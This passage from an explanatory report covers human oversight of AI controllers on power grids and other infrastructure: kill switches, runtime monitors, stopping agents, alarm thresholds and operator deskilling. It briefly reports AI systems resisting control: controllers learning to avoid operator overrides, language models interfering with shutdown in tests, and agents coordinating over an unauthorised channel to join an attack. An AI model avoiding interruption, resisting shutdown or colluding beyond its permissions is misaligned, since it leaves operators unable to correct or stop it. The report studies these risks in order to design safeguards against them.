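The switch still needs protection from attackers. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could seize control of an AI kill switch. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine used operators' remote controls to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A remote stop should therefore require stronger proof of identity than a local freeze, and restarting the AI should require stronger proof than stopping it.

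The stop command also needs a route that does not depend on the AI's network. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Engineers couldn't repair the fault remotely because their tools used the same network, so they had to travel to the equipment. A substation can have a hardwired switch that disconnects the AI's outputs, with staff close enough to reach it.

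In some designs, the AI keeps its authority only while it receives a regular permission signal, perhaps every ten seconds, and the fallback takes over if three signals in a row fail to arrive. No stop command is needed, so this works even if the network is down, but a telecoms fault can then withdraw an AI that is working properly in the middle of a cascade. The fallback has to be good enough to make that risk acceptable.

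### Runtime assurance

A human override can't help until somebody notices the problem, whereas runtime assurance automatically checks each action the AI proposes. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a high-performing controller, which here would be the AI, with a simpler fallback whose behaviour engineers have verified and a monitor that switches control between them.

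The AI may act only while the fallback could still keep the system within limits from the resulting state. Let S be the set of states within the limits, and R the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system in S from then on. If the system is in state x and the next check is Δ minutes away, the monitor permits an action only if, under every disturbance the engineers have allowed for,

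x(t) ∈ S for all t from 0 to Δ, and x(Δ) ∈ R.

The fallback takes over if the next action would leave the system in a state from which the fallback could not rescue it. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore never goes outside its safe limits. Checking only that the system is within limits now is not enough, because a line that is one second from tripping is still in service, but load shedding that takes a minute would be too slow to save it.

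On the three surviving lines, demand exceeds the combined rating by 100 MW, and the lines trip after ten minutes. As a rough approximation, this gives them a heat allowance of 1,000 MW-minutes. Suppose the monitor checks every minute and the fallback, load shedding, takes one more minute. The excess could then last for two minutes, so the monitor permits an action if

highest possible excess × 2 minutes ≤ remaining allowance.

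| Time | The AI proposes to | Excess × 2 minutes | Allowance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | Route another 60 MW through the corridor | 320 | 500 | Permitted |
| Minute 7 | Route another 60 MW through the corridor | 320 | 300 | Refused |
| Minute 7 | Wait for the power station | 200 | 300 | Permitted |
| Minute 9 | Wait for the power station | 200 | 100 | Fallback sheds load |

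If demand might rise by 50 MW at any moment, waiting requires an allowance of 300 MW-minutes, so the fallback sheds load at minute 8. Cutting then is safer, but it is a false stop if the power station would have relieved the lines at minute 8.5. A monitor that allows for more disturbances will prevent more cascades but also cut off more customers needlessly.

American F-16 fighters have a similar safeguard. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, ordinary software takes over from the pilot and pulls up. The US Air Force credits this software with saving more than ten pilots. This is good evidence for the basic design, although the software only has to prevent one kind of accident, using one well-tested manoeuvre.

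Working out which states the fallback can recover from is much harder on a large grid, and those states change during a cascade. If relays have already disconnected the customers that the fallback was meant to shed, the monitor may approve an action that the fallback can't recover from. Engineers should have the monitor recalculate after every such event, and use worst-case assumptions if it can't finish in time.

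### Transfer without a jump

Changing controllers can itself disturb the system. Suppose the AI has a power station producing 260 MW, while the fallback controller, running in the background, would order 180 MW. Switching to the fallback would suddenly cut the station's output by 80 MW, and that power would again have to come in over the lines.

The mismatch often comes from the way the fallback works. Many simple controllers calculate

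output = gain × present error + accumulated correction.

While such a controller is on standby, its accumulated correction keeps growing in response to errors it can't influence. Engineers prevent this by continually setting the correction so that both outputs match:

accumulated correction = AI's output − gain × present error.

With a gain of 2 and an error of 10 MW, the correction is 260 − 20 = 240 MW. The fallback therefore orders 20 + 240 = 260 MW at the moment of transfer, then adjusts gradually. A human taking over should likewise find the manual control already set to 260 MW.

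The fallback should not match the AI's output if that output is the danger. If the AI raised the station to 260 MW in error and 180 MW is safe, the fallback should start reducing output to 180 MW at once, as fast as the equipment allows. At 20 MW a minute, the reduction takes four minutes.

### When the human should not win

Some automatic actions should continue even if a person objects. American rules for nuclear plants require the reactor's protective actions, once started, to run to completion. After that, only a deliberate operator action can return the system to normal. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling too early because a gauge suggested there was too much water in the reactor's cooling system, and part of the core melted.

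Aviation adopted a comparable rule after a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same altitude, and the air traffic controller told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

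The two onboard systems had coordinated by radio so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. The controller did not know this, and his instruction undid the arrangement. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, for instance by stalling it.

These rules make sense because a person has too little time to do better, and because stopping an action halfway may be worse than completing it or never starting it. They also depend on reliable triggers and on false alarms doing little harm. MCAS met almost none of these conditions.

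| Condition | Reactor shutdown | Collision avoidance | Original MCAS | Learned grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for a person to do better | Often | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Stopping halfway is dangerous | Yes | Yes, the other crew relies on it | No | Sometimes |
| One bad sensor cannot trigger it | Yes | Not always | No | Depends on the design |
| A false alarm does little harm | Usually | Usually | No | Not if it sheds load |
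| Engineers can test the logic thoroughly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they assumed fast pilots | Only partly |

Even a reactor shutdown can harm others. If a 1 GW reactor stops on the 30 GW system, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.2 Hz per second. The rule still allows the shutdown because damage to the reactor would be far worse. Fixed relays that shed load as frequency falls are the strongest candidates for protected status on a grid. A learned controller should not have the same status merely because it reacts equally fast.

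### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent can send orders to other systems, and those orders may remain in effect after the agent stops. The NCSC addressed this in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so they should also be able to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the underlying model.

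Those measures prevent new orders but do not cancel those already sent. Gulf News gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is stopped after sending a payment instruction. The business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether it can still be stopped.

On a grid, stopping an agent at the wrong moment can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving 100 MW of production from one power station to another. At 2:00 p.m. it tells the first station to reduce output, and at 2:01 it plans to tell the second to increase output. If the operator stops the agent between the two orders, the grid is left 100 MW short. Cancelling the first order solves the problem only if the station hasn't yet acted on it. Otherwise the operator has to send the second order.

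Engineers can send all the agent's orders through a gateway that the agent doesn't control. The gateway records each order, links those that depend on one another and gives each an expiry time. When the operator presses stop, the gateway rejects new orders, holds those still waiting and lists those already under way. The operator then chooses which to cancel, reverse or complete. The gateway must have its own connection to the power stations, because otherwise cutting the agent's network might also block the cancellations.

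Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that agents told to stop have lost access to systems and stopped acting. It recommends testing agents as a team. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A drill for infrastructure should also check the equipment that receives agents' orders, because it may still be carrying out old ones.

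The default action matters if nobody responds. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that for its most severe alerts it pauses the relevant activity unless responders show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Stopping by default protects against an absent or undecided responder, but in the case of the four lines, a 30-minute wait would end 20 minutes after the remaining lines began to trip.

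### Training an AI that operators sometimes interrupt

An AI that learns from its experience in operation can learn to avoid overrides, even if it has no concept of an operator. Suppose one switching action leads to a state where the AI's best next step earns 10 points. Operators dislike that step, and half the time they replace it with a cautious one that earns 2. An AI that learns from what actually happened will estimate the original action's value at 6, the average. It will then choose an alternative worth 8 at a substation where operators rarely intervene.

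An AI can also learn to rely on operators to rescue it. Suppose that after a risky action, the AI's own best next step is worth 2, but half the time operators step in with a remedy worth 12. The risky action is then worth 7 on average, so the AI will prefer it to a safe action worth 5.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, defined the goal as an AI that eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. They compared two standard learning methods, which value an action differently:

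- **Q-learning:** immediate reward + discount × value of the best next action
- **Sarsa:** immediate reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken

If we ignore immediate rewards and discounting, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to the action that operators often overrule and 2 to the risky one. Sarsa assigns them distorted values of 6 and 7. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the AI keeps exploring enough, and showed how to modify Sarsa so that it is too.

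The proof covers simple learners that repeatedly try every action in every state, which no grid controller could do. Q-learning works regardless of who chose an action, but it requires an accurate record of which action the equipment carried out. If the AI orders a power cut in one district and the operator substitutes a cut in another, a poorly kept log may attribute the result to the AI's choice. Engineers who retrain a controller on operating records should therefore use the commands that took effect, not the ones the AI proposed.

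Safe interruptibility removes one incentive to avoid the stop control but does not guarantee that a system will obey it. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, so the stop should work without the model's cooperation.

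## Getting the AI to ask for help in time

A controller that can detect when it is about to fail could raise an alarm, so the operator wouldn't have to watch it constantly. The alarm has to come early enough for the operator to act, and false alarms have to be rare enough that operators still take the alarm seriously.

### The "power network with trust" competition

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one of RTE's grid competitions, which tested whether AI agents could ask for help in time. Each entrant's agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 separate weeks, while a simulated opponent disconnected about one line a day. The agent could raise an alarm if it expected to lose control, naming which of three areas the trouble would start in. Alarms counted for 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid for 70%.

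The organisers discouraged constant alarms by giving the imaginary operator an "attention budget". Each alarm uses 1 unit. The budget can't exceed 3 units and recovers at 1.5 units a day, so replacing the unit used by one alarm takes 16 hours. An agent can't raise an alarm when less than 1 unit is left.

A week without a failure earns the full 100 points for alarms. If the grid fails after a valid alarm, the agent scores

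100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor.

The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning because an operator needs time to study the problem. Alarms raised less than 10 minutes or more than an hour before a failure don't count, and a failure without a valid alarm carries a 200-point penalty.

Suppose an agent starts the day with a full budget and raises three alarms during a difficult morning, each for an overload it then fixes.

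| Time | Event | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | First alarm | 2.00 |
| 8:30 a.m. | Second alarm | 1.03 |
| 9:00 a.m. | Third alarm | 0.06 |
| 5:25 p.m. | The agent predicts a blackout but can't afford an alarm | 0.59 |
| 6:00 p.m. | Blackout, with a penalty of 200 points | 0.62 |

If the agent had skipped the third alarm, it would have had 1.59 units at 5:25 p.m. It could then have given exactly 35 minutes' warning and scored 100 points, or 67 if it named the wrong area.

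### How the leading agents did

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Many of the missed failures came right after the opponent cut a high-voltage line, which left no time for a useful warning. In one week the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget.

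Both agents were poor at locating the trouble. The scores Marot and colleagues list for individual failures fit the formula only if the timing penalty is squared. If it is, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Guessing would have got about three right.

Most alarms were also not followed by a failure. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for about 132 days in total, so it raised roughly 83 alarms and predicted five failures. Some of the other alarms may have warned of real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

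The winner looked up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload, and its budget was below 1 unit 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. An alarm should therefore depend on what the controller can fix as well as on the state of the grid.

Marot and colleagues' experiments also suggest that better controllers fail less often but in ways that are harder to predict. A simple rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the controller did nothing, but in only 10 when the controller took corrective action, because many of the overloads no longer led to a blackout and the alarms used up the alarm budget. Adding a simulation of what would happen if the opponent cut each line raised these figures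 to 21 and 13.

No human took part in the competition, and the alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The results therefore show how well agents predict their own failures, but not whether an operator could have prevented the blackouts. The budget is better suited to training and scoring than to a real control room, where a hard cap could block a critical alarm.

### From 2021 to 2026

The 2023 competition made the agents' task easier. They had to raise an alert if they might not cope with losing a line in the next hour, instead of predicting a blackout that might depend on a random line failure. An example agent in Grid2Op (2023), the simulator that the competitions use, simulates the loss of each line that the opponent might attack and raises alerts for the worst cases. Grid operators already assess this when they check whether the network could survive losing one element.

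*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by Artelys, one of the leading entrants, reports that the company's agent scored 61 for its alerts, compared with 49 and 47 for two other top entrants. The next entrant on the leaderboard the company reports scored slightly higher on running the grid and much higher on using renewable energy, so it was the alerts that put Artelys first. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, place Artelys second in the competition. These scores aren't comparable with those of 2021, because the grid and the rules had changed. Agents are also slow to learn when to send alerts. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the alert reward is zero except after an attack or a blackout, so an agent rarely finds out whether an alert was justified.

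AI has advanced more slowly in control rooms than in the competitions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support for transmission operators as still at an early stage. One of the first tools in use, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, lists newer research systems such as Grid-Agent, which plans a remedy, validates it and can roll it back. A remedy that fails validation would be a natural trigger for calling a person, though validation does not by itself settle when to do so.

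### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if failures are rare. Suppose one hour in 1,000 comes just before a failure, and an AI raises an alarm in 95% of those hours and in 2% of all others. In 100,000 hours, the AI catches 95 of the 100 dangerous hours and raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are true.

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 4.8%. For half the alarms to be true, the AI would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of ordinary hours to about 0.1%. An attention budget would not expose the problem either, because this AI raises about one alarm every two days, well within the competition's allowance of three.

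The share of true alarms depends heavily on conditions. If two lines are already out, perhaps one hour in 20 is followed by a failure. The same alarm would be true 71% of the time, provided its error rates stayed the same. Operators should see these conditions next to the alarm, because a warning they could reasonably doubt on a quiet night needs immediate attention in a storm.

### Choosing a threshold

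The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets off. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, raising it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + net benefit of a true one).

Suppose a true alarm prevents $5 million of damage. If a false alarm costs only $500 of an operator's time, the AI should raise an alarm whenever the chance of failure is above 0.01%. But if the alarm automatically sheds load, and a needless cut costs $1 million, the threshold is about 17%. A predicted chance of failure between those two thresholds is high enough to ask a person to look, but too low to cut load automatically.

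This test applies to the least certain alarm the AI would raise, not to the average. Suppose engineers can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Strict | 70 | 200 | 26% |

The sensitive setting catches 25 more failures but raises about 1,800 more false alarms, so only 1.4% of the extra alarms are true. At $500 a check, the extra alarms are still well worth the cost.

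The calculation assumes that operators investigate every alarm. If they respond in time to fewer than about 74% of the sensitive setting's alarms, that setting catches fewer failures than the strict setting would if they investigated all of its alarms. In experiments that the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who responded at that rate here would investigate 4.5% of the alarms and catch about four failures out of 100. Trained operators may do better than people in a laboratory, so a grid company should measure its own crews' response rate before choosing the sensitive setting.

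### Alarm floods

During a cascade, the difficulty is the number of alarms that arrive within a few minutes, even if all of them are true. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the plant's alarms were labeled high priority, so the labels did little to help the operators decide which to handle first.

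Operators may miss an AI's request for help if it arrives in a flood of alarms. The request should have a separate display and sound, and the AI should group alarms that share a cause. For example, if one of four lines trips, it might set off one alarm for the open breaker, three for overloads and several for low voltage. The operator needs a single message that one line has tripped and the other three will follow in ten minutes.

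Grouping can also hide a second fault. If a transformer happens to fail in the same minute, software may wrongly group its alarm with those from the first fault. The original alarms should stay available, and any that the first fault doesn't explain should appear separately.

### The San Francisco power cut

Many AI systems may ask for help at once, as Waymo's driverless cars did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

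Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars waited at dark signals.

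Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. It suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The city's account, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), shows how the delays spread to other services:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation that had caused the power cut at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in.
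- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of more than two and a half hours on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.
- The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are incomplete because staff were dealing with the emergency. The records still show that suspending new rides did not quickly clear the cars already on the streets. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

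Extra staff might not have solved the whole problem. Gaslamp reported that a Waymo spokesperson also blamed the power cut's effect on local connectivity. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have had to free the cars in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

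Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. California has also set response times. Emergency workers must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The California Public Utilities Commission's follow-up has been narrower so far. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers topics such as permits, airports and vehicle design, but has no section on stoppages or remote assistance.

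### When requests arrive faster than answers

A small shortage of staff can soon cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each handle one request every 30 seconds, so together they clear 40 a minute. (These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's.) If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog.

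Delays can also lead to more requests, since a car waiting at a junction blocks others, which may then ask for help too. Ten more workers would only stop the backlog from growing. Reducing the number of requests works better. If one supervisor confirms that every signal in a district is dark, and this removes half the requests, arrivals fall to 30 a minute and the original 20 workers can keep up.

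The supervisor's single answer is riskier than any one of the answers it replaces, because a mistake affects every car in the district. The answer should expire after a set time and should not apply at junctions where police are directing traffic or a car's sensors are blocked.

A power grid could have the same problem with far fewer requests. Suppose an AI needs approval for 12 switching actions, and one operator takes two minutes to check each. If the overloaded lines trip after ten minutes, the operator can check only five. The AI should either combine the 12 actions into one plan, with a simulation of the result, or first request approval for the actions that would reduce the load on the lines most.

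### Rules for asking

The AI should work back from the deadline to decide when to ask for help. If a power station needs eight minutes to carry out an order, 35 minutes' warning leaves the crew 27 minutes to respond. On the illustrative distribution used earlier, 98% of crews would respond in that time. With ten minutes' warning, the crew would have two minutes, and almost none could respond in time. The AI should also subtract any time requests spend in a queue. If they queue for 15 minutes, 35 minutes' warning leaves the crew 12 minutes, and 75% would respond in time.

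The request should give the operator enough information to decide without having to reconstruct the whole event. On the four lines, a request sent just after the first trip could contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | One line tripped at 2:00 p.m., and the other three carry 333 MW each |
| Deadline | The lines will trip at about 2:10, so load shedding must start by 2:09 |
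| What the AI has tried | It has called on the batteries, but they are empty |
| Proposal | Cut 100 MW in two districts that have no hospital |
| Evidence | A separate simulation shows 300 MW on each line afterwards |
| If nobody answers | The AI sheds the 100 MW at 2:09 |

The default action in the last row needs approval in advance, and it should be the least harmful action that still works at the deadline. Waiting is a good default only if the system can hold its present state. Lines at 333 MW can't, and a car stopped in a junction may be safe for its passengers but may block an ambulance. If there is room, a robotaxi that expects to need help should pull out of the traffic lane before asking. The default must also work without a network connection, since the event that causes the requests may also cut the connection.

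Operating companies also need a default for the whole fleet. For example, the dispatch system could automatically stop sending vehicles into the area if the average wait passes two minutes. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after its requests surged. In the illustrative queue, an automatic limit would have taken effect after about four minutes, when the backlog passed 80.

SFMTA asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with public agencies. A useful exercise would have every vehicle or substation ask for help within the same few minutes, with part of the communications network switched off and some requests left unanswered.

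## Keeping operators able to take over

Even a timely request for help is of little use if the operator no longer knows how to do the job. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the ones they can't, which tend to be the rare and difficult cases. Operators get little practice for these cases because the automation does everything else.

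Her examples came from process plants and flight decks with conventional automation. An experienced plant operator brings the output to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. On the four lines, such an operator might cut 60 MW of load, wait to see the effect, cut another 80 MW and then have to reconnect 40 MW. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.

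Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand. If 10% of a control room's staff leave each year and are replaced by people who have worked only with the AI, then after seven years fewer than half the staff will have run the system by hand.

### Four ways to lose the ability to take over

Operator dependence is the loss of the human ability, staffing or information needed to run a system without its automation. It can take four forms, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

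| What is lost | Example on the four lines | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | The operator knows that 100 MW must go but cuts too much | Practice at the controls |
| Awareness of the current state | The operator doesn't know that the batteries are empty | Time to catch up, and displays that work without the AI |
| Willingness to disagree | The operator doubts the AI's figure but approves it anyway | Drills in which the AI is wrong |
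| Staffing | One person is on shift, and manual operation needs three | More people on site, or a fallback that runs until they arrive |

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the system to take control of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An expert who has not been following the corridor would need much of the ten minutes before the lines trip to catch up. People can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

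Automation bias is a reluctance to disagree with a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists classifications that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The radiologists were reading still images with no deadline. A grid operator with nine minutes left to act has less opportunity to check, so the bias may well be stronger.

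### Experiments on returning to manual control

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, people with more automation tended to perform better while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down, where +1 means performance always improves with more automation and −1 means it always gets worse. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Performance fell with more automation in five of them, showed little or no relation to it in three, and improved in one.

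The damage seemed greatest when automation went from presenting information to choosing actions. The correlation after a failure was then −0.90, but the results listed for each experiment imply that this figure is based on only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. The experiments support having operators choose among remedies while an AI predicts the loads, but they can't show how much difference this would make to a trained crew.

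Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness and did not harm their handling of a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automated procedures had kept working and the failure was a plant valve that did not close. They also objected that crews in the awareness test had to identify which readings were important, not report their values, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference.

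The objection about the valve is persuasive. The nuclear result is reasonable evidence that working automation can help a crew deal with broken equipment, so a tripped line alone is not a good reason to disconnect an AI. But it provides little evidence about what happens when the AI itself fails. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested expert operators in a realistic rail-signalling simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings, so the effects are not confined to students.

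Pilots' thinking skills may fade faster than their manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures without the automation. Grid operators mostly need thinking skills, because the physical part of their work may be no more than a few clicks.

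### Endoscopists who worked with AI

The most direct recent evidence on learned models comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

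The AI may not have caused all of this fall. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors had become worse at searching in general or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences.

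Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

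Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to a sudden failure, in which operators lose an AI they were using a minute earlier. Manual practice may not be enough to prevent deskilling, because the doctors' detection rate fell even though they did 47% of their later examinations without the AI. Any control room is likely to schedule far less manual work than that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which practice alone would not fix.

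Both studies measured how well people spot something in an image. Running a grid also requires predicting how the network will respond to an action, and neither study had an AI fail mid-task. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The Polish result is a good reason to measure how operators perform without AI, but its six-point fall should not be used as an estimate for control rooms.

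### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. This caused the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to a mode with fewer protections, and the crew unexpectedly had to take control. The captain had already left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

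One copilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators, found that the crew did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. It went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

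The original fault lasted less than a minute. If the crew had kept the nose and engine power close to their normal cruise settings, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the readings returned. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed. Other crews kept control after losing their airspeed readings in similar conditions, so a surprise handover need not end in disaster.

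The autopilot was conventional automation, but a similar handover could happen on a grid. If an AI withdraws because its sensors disagree, the operator receives the same bad data. The handover message should identify the suspect reading and give a safe action for the next few minutes. Bainbridge called this buying time with "overlearned" responses, which she thought required frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Encouraging crews to distrust machines is not enough, because the Air France crew failed to act on a correct warning.

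### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. On the four lines, an operator could choose every action for the first hour of a shift, which would also help them learn the current state of the grid. The runtime monitor could still block a dangerous command. The AI would record what it would have done but hide this until the operator had decided, and comparing the two decisions afterwards would give the operator feedback.

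Ordinary shifts contain few emergencies, so crews also need simulator drills. The instructor should remove the AI without warning in the middle of an overload, with some of its orders only partly carried out. A drill that started with the AI already off would be too easy, because the crew would have followed events from the beginning.

In other drills the AI should stay on and give some bad advice. Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's failures in training checked its later advice more carefully, though some still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Instructors should score crews on both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. If 4 of an AI's 20 recommendations are wrong, a crew that rejects all 20 catches every mistake but also rejects 16 good remedies.

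Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to be trained in general strategies. She found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to "provide intelligence".

### Staffing and displays

A company should base its staffing on the work operators would have to do without the AI. Suppose running one corridor by hand requires a decision every five minutes, and each decision takes three minutes. That fills 60% of one operator's time. The company may have one operator watching four corridors while the AI runs them, but running all four by hand would take 2.4 operators' time, so it would need at least three people.

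If the other two operators are at home and need 45 minutes to arrive and another 15 to 30 to learn the state of the grid, the fallback has to work with one operator for 60 to 75 minutes. If it can't, the other two need to be on site.

Operators also need information that doesn't pass through the AI. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal for directly wired displays of the most important readings, with software displays for the details. On a power grid, the wired displays would show the current on each line, the position of each breaker and the frequency. Separate wiring is not always enough, because sensors of the same type can fail together. Air France 447 had three airspeed probes of the same type, and ice blocked them at about the same time.

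The display should also show how much the AI is intervening. If it keeps the lines at 250 MW each by drawing more and more from the batteries, the line readings will look normal until the batteries are empty.

### A test of the fallback

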